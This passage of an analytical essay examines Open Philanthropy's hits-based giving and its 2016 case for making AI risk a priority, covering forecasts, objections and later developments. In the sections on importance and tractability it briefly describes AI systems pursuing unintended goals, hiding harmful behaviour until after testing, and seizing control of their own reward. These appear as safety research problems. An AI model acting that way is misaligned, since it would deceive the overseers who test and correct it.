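The rule about writing changed how Open Philanthropy made grants. Karnofsky feared that staff would drop good grants because they would be hard to explain publicly. Staff therefore argued for a grant in an internal document, and other people turned that document into a public page after Tuna and Karnofsky had approved the basic idea. This freed staff to consider complicated cases, but outsiders read an account prepared for them after the main decision.

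Without the seven rules, Karnofsky still judged grants by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. He also wanted staff to estimate how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals, and how much damage it could do if it was misguided. Beyond that, he relied mostly on knowledgeable people.

Someone at Open Philanthropy had to understand the cause deeply, or build trust with someone who did. Karnofsky reasoned that if a project looks exciting to a newcomer, other funders have probably noticed it too. Either they are already paying for it, in which case more money adds little, or they have turned it down, perhaps for good reasons. He therefore wanted staff to know the other funders in a field and to hesitate before funding anything that seemed a natural fit for one of them.

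He also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because he thought a compromise among many people would probably be reasonable but was unlikely to be extraordinary. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a well-informed reviewer approves 40 per cent of the strange proposals that are good and 20 per cent of those that are bad. Out of 100 strange proposals, 10 of them good, this reviewer will fund about 4 good ones and 18 bad ones. If five such reviewers judge independently and must all agree, each good proposal has about a 1 per cent chance (0.4⁵) of passing, so the committee will probably fund nothing. Accepting 18 bad grants to get 4 good ones is a fair trade if bad grants only waste money, but a poor one if they can do serious harm.

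Karnofsky also wanted grant recipients to use their own judgement. He preferred to support strong leaders with few or no strings attached, rather than pay unremarkable organisations to carry out plans that appealed to the funder. In his ideal case, a trusted specialist on the staff is very excited about someone whose unusual approach few others appreciate. The idea sounds strange to Karnofsky at first, but the specialist has already thought carefully about every objection he raises.

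This is a useful test of preparation, but a specialist who has spent years on a mistaken idea will also have answers ready, so the method depends heavily on choosing the right specialist. Karnofsky agreed, telling Wiblin that a donor's most important decision is probably choosing who makes the decisions.

### What ten failures would show

Karnofsky liked to describe hits-based giving as ten bets, of which nine fail and one succeeds so well that it pays for the rest. That is only the average result. Suppose a funder makes ten of the risky $1 million grants, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of success:

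- All ten fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent.
- Exactly one succeeds with probability 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, about 39 per cent.
- Two or more succeed in the remaining 26 per cent of cases.

Ten safe grants would certainly prevent 5,000 deaths. The risky portfolio has the same expected value, but it does worse 35 per cent of the time, equally well 39 per cent and better 26 per cent.

Making more grants reduces the chance that they all fail, to below 1 per cent at 44 grants, but only if the grants succeed or fail independently. Grants on AI risk share some premises, for example that advanced AI could be very dangerous and that work done years beforehand can help. In the extreme case, the success of every grant depends entirely on one shared premise. If that premise has a 10 per cent chance of being true, the chance that every grant fails is 90 per cent, however many the funder makes.

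Ten failures are also weak evidence about whether the funder has good judgement. Suppose a second funder chooses badly, and each of its grants has only a 1 per cent chance of success. The probability that all ten fail is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, so ten failures are about 2.6 times as likely under bad judgement as under good judgement. Someone who began with even odds between the two should now think bad judgement about 72 per cent likely, which is a reason to worry but far from proof. After 44 failures the ratio would be about 66 to 1, which is strong evidence. But a project that needs 30 years to succeed looks the same as a failure for most of that time.

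Forecasts can give an answer sooner. Open Philanthropy's internal form asked staff for measurable predictions about each grant, with probabilities. Karnofsky's example at the 2017 event was a grant for animal welfare campaigns in India. The investigator might put an 80 per cent chance on at least one company making a major pledge within two years, and a 20 per cent chance on many companies doing so. Staff would later check whether the things they had called 80 per cent likely had happened about 80 per cent of the time. If only ten of 20 independent forecasts at 80 per cent came true, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in 400 attempts.

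Such forecasts mostly test judgement about the near future. On AI risk, a funder could predict the exact number of researchers and good papers and still be wrong to think the papers made AI safer. More useful evidence would come from people with no stake in the grant. Outside researchers might start using the work, or reviewers who didn't know its authors might rate it above similar work. Karnofsky's idea of a successful bet included persuading people who had doubted it, and a funder can look for signs of that long before the final result.

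### Objections and replies

The main worry about the doctrine is that nothing could count against it. If a funder expects most grants to fail, thinks success may take decades and believes good ideas look bad to outsiders, it can treat failure, delay and criticism as expected. Ben Hoffman argued in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (2017) that Open Philanthropy had gained more trust and responsibility without an objective record of benefits. GiveWell measured its own impact largely by how much money people gave on its advice, which reflects their trust in it rather than how much good the money did. Hoffman wanted outsiders to wait for audited results before trusting Open Philanthropy with more, and accepted that this would slow good programmes as well as bad ones.

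His example was VillageReach, a charity that helped Mozambique distribute vaccines. GiveWell had estimated that VillageReach could save a life for $1,000, and its recommendation brought the charity over $2 million. GiveWell later doubted its conclusions about the charity's pilot project, but on its web page for VillageReach it mainly explained that the project had run short of uses for the money. A reader commenting on *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* found a March 2012 blog post in which GiveWell had raised the doubts publicly. GiveWell had disclosed the problem, but a donor could easily have missed it. Failures are much harder to spot among grants with distant goals than at a charity like VillageReach, which was chosen for its strong evidence.

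Another commenter compared Open Philanthropy with a secretive hedge fund. Investors don't need to know how the fund makes its decisions, because they can see its returns. The comparison with venture capital is weakest here, because a philanthropist who funds work on AI risk has no such figure to show. Outsiders therefore lose much more when the reasoning is kept secret.

Karnofsky's reply was that Open Philanthropy should be open about its reasoning. For each decision, he wanted readers to see the main arguments on both sides, the key premises, the process, and what they could do to reach a confident view of their own. He conceded that this would not always convince people who didn't already trust Open Philanthropy. As GiveWell Labs, Open Philanthropy had set itself a stricter standard. It would accept projects that might fail only if it could recognise a failure, document it, discuss it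 publicly and learn from it. The two positions are compatible only if staff say in advance what failure would look like. A funder that keeps such records will at least know how many of its bets failed, which Karnofsky could not find out about past philanthropists.

Karnofsky admitted that friendships greatly increased the risk that his staff weren't being objective. He still thought that strict rules would do more harm than good. If a few projects account for most of the impact, and the people who best understand an unusual cause tend to be friends, then excluding friends might exclude the best project. Open Philanthropy would instead tell its decision-makers about any connections, look for opposing views, and ask staff without such ties for their opinion. In August 2017 it stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with organisations it worked with, so outsiders lost one way to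 check for bias.

This defence is only partly convincing. Karnofsky argued against requiring friends to withdraw as advisers and applicants, but a funder could let them advise and apply while someone without those ties makes the decision. The argument about rare successes also counts against relying on friends, since a funder who mostly hears from them will miss the best ideas of strangers. Funders get little honest criticism in any case. Karnofsky told Wiblin the old joke that philanthropists never tell a bad joke, because everyone laughs to stay on their good side.

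The last major objection is that a large effect can be harmful. The comparison between 500 and 5,000 deaths assumes that the risky grant can do no harm. If it also had a 5 per cent chance of causing 10,000 deaths, its expected value would fall to zero. Karnofsky's instruction to consider the worst plausible case addresses this, but only if staff look for harm. The philosopher Leif Wenar (2024), in an essay for *Wired*, accused GiveWell of leaving known harms out of its calculations while putting numbers on equally uncertain benefits. He cited a charity that paid mothers in northern Nigeria to have their children vaccinated. GiveWell's analysis included a report that a bandit looking for the charity's money had killed two people, but its estimate of the charity's effects left out the deaths. Wenar was writing about effective altruism in general, and these programmes were well studied, but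 harms are even easier to overlook in speculative ones.

Wenar also thought that expected-value reasoning left enormous room for self-serving bias. He recalled that Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, said he would repeatedly play a double-or-nothing game with a 51 per cent chance of creating another Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying all human life. The expected value rises with every round, but humanity has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving ten. Hits-based giving doesn't carry this risk as long as each failure loses only the money granted. A grant that might cause an irreversible disaster doesn't belong in such a portfolio, because no later success could make up for the harm.

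Karnofsky expected many people to see his approach as arrogance, and he named three differences they could observe. Unlike an arrogant funder, a good hits-based funder admits doubt even when spending heavily, and works hard to understand both sides before reaching a conclusion. Arrogant people may also decide that their ends justify deception or coercion, whereas Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to keep to honesty and everyday ethics. These are sensible standards, and honesty in particular limits the damage a mistaken funder can do. But a funder that meets them can still back the wrong idea. Most ideas that look strange to outsiders really are bad, so a funder also needs some evidence that its own strange ideas are better than the rest.

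### The doctrine under Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy published a new explanation of hits-based giving in late 2025, when it became Coefficient Giving, as Jeremy Klemin announced in its newsletter. The new *Hits-Based Giving* keeps the two imaginary grants, the comparison with venture capital, and the examples of the Green Revolution and the pill. It replaces the conservative legal movement with the polio vaccine, a much less divisive success.

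The new version is more cautious. In 2016 Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy would fail. Coefficient Giving now expects some grants to have no impact, many to do about as well as it predicted, and a few to produce a disproportionate share of the good. It suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which it considers a practical reason to favour safer grants in some cases. It still doesn't require strong evidence, but it won't fund a project if it can't tell what success would look like. It looks for people with strong track records, and it records and tracks forecasts. These changes answer part of Hoffman's objection, but the page no longer has a principle about conflicts of interest or echo chambers.

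Berger's views have moved in the same direction. He used to expect the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, with little worth funding in between. He now thinks that high-impact grants exist at every level of risk, including medium-risk work such as policy advocacy and scientific research.

Coefficient Giving can also cite successes of its own. In 2017 it began making large grants to David Baker's laboratory, which used machine learning to design proteins, and Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. It was the first major funder of a movement to make American cities allow more housing. The cage-free campaigns have won commitments from over 2,700 companies. The disappointments it lists include gene-drive research against malaria, which hasn't yet saved any lives, and a push for pandemic funding that mostly failed. These examples are a selection, like Karnofsky's historical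 cases, though Coefficient Giving knows the full list they came from. None of the three successes is a grant on AI risk. Berger counts the growth of AI safety research as a good return on early funding, but nobody can yet show how much that growth has reduced the danger.

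## The case of May 2016 for making AI risk a priority

Karnofsky made the argument in two blog posts in May 2016. In the first he defined the kind of AI that concerned him and estimated how soon it might arrive. In the second he measured the cause against Open Philanthropy's three criteria and announced what Open Philanthropy would commit to it. The argument has five premises:

1. AI could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
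2. There is at least a 10 per cent chance that someone will develop such AI within 20 years.
3. Such AI could cause a global catastrophe, through misuse or by accident.
4. Few people, and hardly any large donors, are trying to prevent this.
5. Useful work can begin now, while nobody knows what the technology will look like.

Karnofsky had long thought the cause important and neglected. His biggest doubt was whether anyone could do useful work so early. The forecast was the hardest premise for readers to check, because much of his evidence was private.

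### What counts as transformative AI

Karnofsky called this technology transformative AI, which he defined roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The best outcomes he had considered in American policy were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while for AI he asked whether the effects could match the largest changes in history. He thought it would be a mistake to dismiss another such transition as unprecedented, because new technologies and ideas had driven both revolutions and one had happened within the past 300 years.

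Because the rough definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- **Science:** AI systems can do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that people come to regard as the main cause of such a transition.
- **Work:** AI systems can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
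- **AI-centred technology:** surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI becomes the main cause of such a transition.

Neither definition strictly implies the other. An AI system could meet the condition about work as soon as it could do the jobs, even if no employer had yet used it, whereas the rough definition requires the world to change. The gap could last for years. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI could speed up its own adoption by doing the integration work that companies now need specialists for, but that regulation could hold adoption back for more than three years.

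Transformative AI is mostly a less demanding idea than superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world while lacking many ordinary human abilities. Transformative AI could arrive in many ways, which makes it more likely than any one of them but also makes the forecast harder to score. People also still use "transformative AI" differently. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, for example, applies it to the point that matters most for planning strategies and careers.

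### The forecast and its evidence

Karnofsky estimated that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by May 2036). He gave this estimate "moderate robustness", meaning he was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also support a figure of 10 per cent or more. He gave "high robustness" to a figure of at least 1 per cent, meaning he was highly confident that such an investigation would not support a lower one.

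He started with surveys of experts. In the best one available, published in 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked leading AI researchers when they thought there would be a 10 per cent chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within his window. But he suspected that most respondents had answered off the top of their heads. They might also be unusually enthusiastic about AI, and many might have overlooked how fast money and people were entering the field. These biases would push the estimates in opposite directions, so he gave the survey little weight.

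Some estimates suggested that affordable computers already matched the raw processing power of a human brain, or had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years. That would remove one possible obstacle to advanced AI, but researchers might still not know what program to run.

Most of his case came from recent progress in deep learning. In the ImageNet competition, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows and fails if all five are wrong. The best team's failure rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1 per cent. On a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, the transcription error rate fell from about 24 per cent in 2011 to about 8 per cent in 2015. One system learned to play many Atari games at roughly human level without being adjusted for each game.

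The crucial question was whether progress would keep coming from a few general methods. Automating science would take a very large number of separate discoveries if reading papers, choosing questions and designing experiments each needed a fundamentally different algorithm, but a few breakthroughs might be enough if one method, with small changes, could learn all of them. Karnofsky thought that neither AI research nor neuroscience ruled out either possibility. He thought it realistically possible that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar importance, would be enough for transformative AI.

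To test this, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt listed the "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that humans manage and AI did not. Three other early-career researchers met them at Open Philanthropy's offices and then helped refine the list. The six found no problem that clearly required many major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error, and the list did not seem especially long. Several problems might share a solution. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several difficult steps, some involving slow experiments and regulatory approval. Together, the views of those working on the list suggested a chance of at least 10 per cent.

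Readers could not see the list, which Karnofsky left to the researchers to publish. He had not documented many of the conversations behind his estimate, and he didn't expect to convince outsiders. The only ways he could think of for them to reach his view were to become experts or build their own trusting relationships with experts. Readers could check the surveys and the published results in deep learning, but he admitted these alone did not justify his figure.

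The make-up of the group is a serious weakness. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were close friends of Karnofsky's whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and all six researchers were early in their careers. People willing to spend months listing the obstacles to very powerful AI may already expect it fairly soon. Their list will also miss problems that nobody has met yet, as Karnofsky acknowledged. The exercise is decent evidence that well-informed researchers could hold his view, but much weaker evidence that most of them would.

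Secrecy may also have caused problems beyond this one forecast. A commenter on a later critique, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or whom it regarded as senior advisers. The speakers wanted to take seriously the possibility that advanced AI would arrive early. They insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If this one person's memory is accurate, outsiders had a poor picture of what some of the best-informed people believed.

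### Objections to the forecast

Some prominent researchers thought the discussion was premature. Andrew Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky thought this could be true of some kinds of advanced AI, but he had found no systematic argument for it, and the surveys suggested that many of Ng's colleagues disagreed.

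Others pointed to past false alarms. Luke Muehlhauser had studied old predictions about AI for Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky concluded that researchers had been badly overoptimistic in at least one period, before the mid-1970s. He thought there was a substantial chance he would have believed them at the time. Since then, researchers had been fairly cautious. One long false alarm is a reason to discount enthusiasts' forecasts somewhat, but it can't show that a 10 per cent chance is too high, since most events correctly given a 10 per cent chance don't happen.

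A harder objection is that Karnofsky got his figure by default. He wrote that he could find no solid justification for going below 10 per cent, but he had no solid basis for any estimate. In 2012 he had criticised MIRI's donors for treating ignorance as a reason to assign a meaningful probability. He now replied that he would have lowered his estimate if the advisers had found a longer and more varied list of problems, or had given lower odds themselves. He also gave a chance of 5 per cent or less within 20 years to each of two other developments that might sound about as likely to someone who had not investigated: meat from stem cells that could compete with ordinary meat, and a highly effective drug against a broad range of cancers.

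This reply answers the charge of Pascal's Mugging, because evidence could have lowered the estimate, which made it more than a refusal to rule out a possibility. It doesn't show that 10 per cent was right, and a reader who distrusted the advisers had little reason to accept that figure.

Later research made the figure look less unusual. In 2021 Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* summarised several estimates of the chance by 2036, most of them from Open Philanthropy's own reports. A newer survey of AI researchers implied about 20 per cent. A comparison of the computing needed to train AI with the computing done by the human brain gave more than 10 per cent. The most conservative method gave a central estimate of 8 per cent, using only basic facts such as how long people had been trying and how many researchers and computers they had used. Open Philanthropy had a stake in the result, but it sent the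 main reports to outside experts and published many of their reviews.

### Importance

Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, for example through better medical diagnosis, fewer road deaths and faster science. He said his worries did not apply to the systems of 2016. He divided future dangers into three groups and chose to focus on misuse and accidents.

Misuse means deliberately using AI for bad ends. If AI greatly speeds up the development of some powerful technology, a dictator or terrorist group could get hold of that technology. Karnofsky thought the potential damage was nearly limitless and might be permanent.

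Accidents come from AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Two causes are the value alignment problem and a system's failure to detect that its circumstances have changed. The harmful behaviour might appear only in complicated real situations, after the system has passed every test, and might at first look like a clever solution. Developers racing each other have less time to look for such faults. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. But people he spoke to disagreed widely, and he thought he might change his mind within a year.

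The third group covers the wider effects of ordinary use, especially job losses and growing inequality. Karnofsky gave these lower priority because they would probably develop gradually enough for society to respond, were less likely to cause a global catastrophe, and were already getting more attention from other people. This choice follows from his criteria, but it depends on the change being gradual, and he warned that sudden progress would make every risk harder to manage.

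An example with invented figures shows how much the forecast matters. Suppose transformative AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, there is a 5 per cent chance that it then kills everyone, and $1 billion of early work would reduce that danger by one-hundredth. The work would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 20,000. With 7.4 billion people alive, that is an expected 370,000 lives saved, at about $2,700 each, compared with Berger's figure of roughly $5,000 per life for well-studied health programmes. If the chance of arrival is only 1 per cent, the cost rises to about $27,000 per life, and the health programmes save more lives per dollar unless the donor also counts future generations.

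Karnofsky put a number only on the chance that transformative AI would arrive. The other two figures in such a calculation are at least as uncertain, and dividing either by ten would reverse the result just as easily. He instead compared AI with other causes. He argued that the stakes were so much higher than in American policy that they more than made up for a 10 per cent chance of mattering within 20 years. He also looked at cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing and great advances in biology, and thought most of them no more likely than transformative AI in that period. Pandemics were the main exception, and Open Philanthropy already worked on those.

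### Neglectedness

AI research as a whole was well funded. Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI's funders had pledged $1 billion. But most of this money went towards making AI more capable, and only a few organisations focused on the risks. Most of these organisations had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream machine learning.

Karnofsky knew of no other private donor of comparable size who was working on AI risk. Musk, the obvious candidate, was giving his time and a good deal of his money to OpenAI. Government agencies had some interest but seemed to be heavily constrained. Karnofsky also wanted institutions with policy expertise to study how governments and companies should respond to different scenarios, and he saw much less of this work than he thought useful.

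The strongest reason for doubt was that the AI laboratories might solve the problem themselves. Several well-funded ones had said they wanted to reduce the risks, and Karnofsky listed among his reservations the possibility that they would do all the necessary work. However, a laboratory can easily say this without acting on it, and one that is competing to build AI has reasons to neglect safety work that would slow it down. A donor without a product to sell was therefore useful even if the laboratories were sincere.

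### Tractability and the 20-year window

Karnofsky used to think that AI would change so much before it became transformative that early technical work would probably be irrelevant. He changed his mind for two reasons. If transformative AI had a real chance of arriving within 20 years, it might well resemble the systems of 2016 in the cases where early work mattered most. He had also become convinced, through conversations, that there were plenty of technical problems worth working on however long transformative AI took to arrive.

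Open Philanthropy listed several of these problems, including value learning, in which a system works out what people want by observing them. Others were preventing a system from seizing control of its own reward, discouraging actions with needlessly far-reaching effects, and making a system detect when its inputs no longer resemble its training data. Researchers could also try to make the workings of neural networks understandable, or prove mathematically that a network has some desirable property. In June Open Philanthropy added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper describing such problems in more detail.

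Solutions might make transformative AI safer directly or lead to methods that would. Even if they didn't, the work would attract and train people who could later work on the real systems. This part of the argument was more secure, since researchers can get better at a subject by working on problems that turn out not to matter. But Karnofsky added that Open Philanthropy would build the field best if the work was good and plausibly useful in its own right. If early grants led people to value the wrong problems, the field could grow without getting any better at preventing accidents.

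Karnofsky considered 20 years an urgent timeline for a philanthropist. Many of the past successes he admired had taken decades, because the donors had supported people and institutions while a field slowly grew. A student who began a doctorate in 2017 might finish in 2022 and need several more years to start a research group. If transformative AI arrived in 2036, that group would have perhaps ten years to work, and a student who started in 2027 would have hardly any. More funding later could not make up for the lost time. If Karnofsky had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have made AI risk a focus area, but with a lower priority.

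The supply of useful projects eventually grew. In 2016 Karnofsky saw few grants that were "shovel-ready", meaning that staff could assess and recommend them without much work. By 2025 he had joined Anthropic and believed that many concrete projects were waiting for people to take them on, according to the show notes of 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on unexploited opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). He had a stake in that view as an early funder of the field and an employee of an AI company. Still, researchers can now test powerful systems that did not exist in 2016. This supports both his view that work would become possible and the view that much of it would have to wait.

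### Twenty-five conversations

In the months before the announcement, Open Philanthropy tried to find out what AI researchers outside its circle thought of the plan, and made a particular effort to reach sceptics. It requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by the time of the announcement. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students and junior researchers at leading institutions.

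Open Philanthropy met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, though a few prominent researchers who it thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. A couple of the researchers it spoke to were highly sceptical. Most of the others had not spent much time on the subject but seemed broadly supportive. As a result, Karnofsky became slightly more positive about the cause.

The missing conversations limit what can be inferred. If "a couple" means two and none of the ten other people was a strong sceptic, sceptics made up 2 of the 35, or 6 per cent. If all ten were, the share was 12 of 35, or 34 per cent. Some of the ten may just not have found a date yet, so the true share is probably in between. The 35 were also not a random sample. Looking for critics should have turned up more of them than random selection would, which makes the low number stronger evidence that strong sceptics were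 rare. But people are often polite to a funder that is about to spend money in their field, and many of the conversations were short.

Karnofsky had also concluded that no academic field could claim expertise on these risks, as he explained that September in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). If so, friendly remarks from people who had hardly considered the question are little evidence that the danger is real. They are much better evidence of whether leading researchers would refuse to have anything to do with the project. Open Philanthropy needed to know this, and most apparently would not refuse.

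The lack of an expert consensus remained the most natural objection to the case. Karnofsky answered it most fully five years later, in *AI Timelines*. He thought that a sensible person who waited for hundreds of specialists to examine the argument, as climate scientists have done with global warming, could miss the years in which action would help most. He also doubted that AI researchers alone could supply the answer, since building a technology and forecasting its effects are different skills. He compared relying on them to relying on solar energy or oil companies to predict climate change. His best hope of finding a fatal flaw was to make the argument prominent enough for capable critics to attack it. That is a reasonable way to invite criticism, but if the argument is wrong, people will commit money and careers to it in the meantime.

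### The fear of premature regulation

Karnofsky thought people could easily do harm in this cause while trying to do good. He believed efforts to draw attention to AI risk had already contributed to exaggerated stories in the press. Such stories could lead governments to regulate too early. He thought this would probably slow down useful systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. Researchers who opposed regulation might then refuse to discuss the risks at all.

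This made him cautious about funding work on misuse and policy. People whose job is to think about a danger have an incentive to draw attention to it, and that attention could lead to the regulation he feared. But he also thought the subject had become prominent enough that premature regulation was a risk whatever Open Philanthropy did. He was therefore interested in supporting institutions that could credibly advise governments on whether and when to act, even if their advice for the foreseeable future was not to.

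His judgement about the systems of 2016 was reasonable. A government that tried to write detailed rules for transformative AI that year would have had very little to base them on. However, his argument about slow growth applies to policy too. Experts on AI policy need years to learn the subject and earn officials' trust, so if it was urgent to train technical researchers, it was also urgent to train policy experts. Technical researchers with a grant to study accidents also have the same incentive to exaggerate a danger as people who work on policy.

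Open Philanthropy later funded a good deal of policy work. Karnofsky recalled in 2025 that many of the people who expected AI soonest had wanted more money for technical research and less effort on policy, which he thought would have been worse. By then he also believed that an AI company could reduce risk by trying out policies that regulators might later make compulsory.

### What Open Philanthropy committed

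Karnofsky described the decision as a bigger bet than Open Philanthropy was making that year on any other focus area. It mainly committed the time of senior staff, which was scarcer than money. He normally preferred causes that had many grants ready to go and needed little staff time, but AI risk was the opposite. He thought a year of concentrated work would put Open Philanthropy in a much better position to find good grants later, and he promised a formal review after about a year.

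Open Philanthropy planned to support existing organisations, pay for research on the most important technical problems, and fund independent policy analysis. It also wanted fellowships for people who could learn both machine learning and the risks of AI. It preferred work that would be useful in many possible futures, to avoid relying on one prediction. It would leave technical assessments to technical experts and ask widely for advice before any major grant.

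Karnofsky listed his reservations at the end of the second post. Besides his doubts about the forecast, neglectedness and the press, he worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community had formed an echo chamber. He also worried that it might be futile to plan for a technology so distant and poorly understood, and that catastrophic accidents might be fairly easy to prevent, in which case early work would look wasteful in hindsight.

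The echo chamber is the most damaging of these, because a mistake shared by one circle of people could have affected several premises at once. The same people had persuaded him that the danger was real, supplied much of the forecast and identified the technical problems, and they ran many of the organisations that needed money. His main check on this was the 25 conversations, which were a much better test of whether researchers objected to the cause than of whether the forecast was sound.

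### The forecast after ten years

By December 2026, slightly more than half of the 20 years had passed, and none of Karnofsky's three conditions had clearly been met. AI could not yet do most of the world's farming, building and nursing, and there was no good evidence that it could do, without human help, the jobs that earn half of all wages. The condition about science is harder to judge, because it depends on which technologies people later credit with transforming the world.

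Progress towards that condition has been very fast, especially in programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems can often complete huge software tasks if the results are easy to check. It predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on difficult tasks of this kind that would take a person years or even decades.

AI has also begun to speed up AI research. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, the average estimated speed-up from AI assistance was about fourfold. An experiment by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found a speed-up of only 4 to 20 per cent, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. An author at Redwood Research estimated a chance of just under 30 per cent that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the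 end of 2028, up from an earlier estimate of about 15 per cent. If that happens, the condition about science could be met soon afterwards, since systems that can do all the work of AI researchers might soon do the work of other scientists.

Karnofsky's estimate hardly changed at first. In 2021 he still put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. His colleague Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report made the comparison with the brain, changed her estimate faster. Within two years, the date by which she thought transformative AI as likely as not moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In December 2025 Karnofsky wrote that he now put the chance above 50 per cent by 2036, and even by about 2031.

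The passing of time alone should have lowered Karnofsky's estimate. Someone who spread a 10 per cent chance evenly over the 20 years, and learned only that the first ten had passed without transformative AI, would give it about a 5 per cent chance (1 − √0.9) in the remaining ten. Moving from 5 to 50 per cent takes evidence that is nearly 20 times as likely if transformative AI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Someone who had put the whole 10 per cent in the second decade would need evidence about nine times as likely. Karnofsky's 10 per cent was a minimum, so his change of mind may have been smaller, but he clearly found the progress of those years far more impressive than he had expected.

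Even a clear result in 2036 will be weak evidence of whether 10 per cent was a good estimate. If transformative AI has arrived by then, Karnofsky will have done better than a sceptic who said 1 per cent, because he gave that outcome ten times the probability. But someone who said 50 per cent will have done better still, having given it five times the probability he did. If it hasn't arrived, he will have done only slightly worse than the sceptic, having given that outcome a 90 per cent chance when the sceptic gave it 99 per cent. He also can't claim credit for a higher figure merely because "at least 10 per cent" allows for one.

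His account of how AI might progress has held up better. He thought deep learning, a general method, might spread to a very wide range of intellectual tasks without a long series of specialised discoveries, and the systems that now write software are deep neural networks. This was more a well-chosen possibility than a firm prediction, since he had also left the opposite open, but many people he spoke to in 2016 had instinctively assumed it was wrong.

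Some people close to Open Philanthropy made bolder forecasts at the time. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* described a 2017 exercise in which eight staff of the Future of Humanity Institute gave median dates for artificial general intelligence ranging from 2024 to 2079. Six of the eight gave dates no later than 2035, so they thought it more likely than not within Karnofsky's window. Early forecasts can also be wrong. Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

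Yudkowsky (2025) made the sharpest criticism in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, published in December 2025. He accused Open Philanthropy of having expected AI too late and underrated the danger. His main target was Cotra's report, but he also refused to give Open Philanthropy credit for conceding a 10 per cent chance of advanced AI by 2036. He imagined a sinking steamship on which someone is shouting for the passengers to get to the lifeboats, and a man in an expensive suit announces that, in his expert analysis, there is a 10 per cent chance of sinking within the week. Yudkowsky considered such concessions one of the main ways effective altruism had done damage.

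One reply was that Open Philanthropy had been among the main groups acting on the possibility that an AI disaster might come soon. Yudkowsky answered that this would excuse it only if people would otherwise have taken the danger less seriously, and he thought the release of ChatGPT in 2022 had done much more to change minds. There is no way to test what would have happened without Open Philanthropy. His objection has some force against an institution that treats a distant median date as settled, but much less against the posts of May 2016, in which Karnofsky offered 10 per cent as a minimum and as a reason to start work at once, when most people acted as though the chance were zero.

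In the comments Karnofsky conceded that his dates might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change had been. He quoted a 2021 post in which he had said he would struggle to understand anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50 per cent, and he now put it above 50 per cent himself. But he denied that a poor prediction proves a poor decision. A trader can buy the right shares and protect against losses without forecasting the full range of future prices. He wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained.

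This is a good defence of the decision to make AI risk a priority, since a 10 per cent chance and a 50 per cent chance both justify it. It works less well for the choice of grants, which depends on how much time the funder expects to have. A funder that expects 20 years can reasonably pay for doctoral students and new university centres, but one that expects five needs people who can already do the work.

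## The grant that launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI, August 2016

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to UC Berkeley so that Stuart Russell could launch CHAI. This was its first large commitment after the May announcement, and it suited a funder that expected to have decades to work with. According to the article *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, it was the funder's biggest grant in the field so far. It was more than four times the size of the 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute.

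### The people and the money

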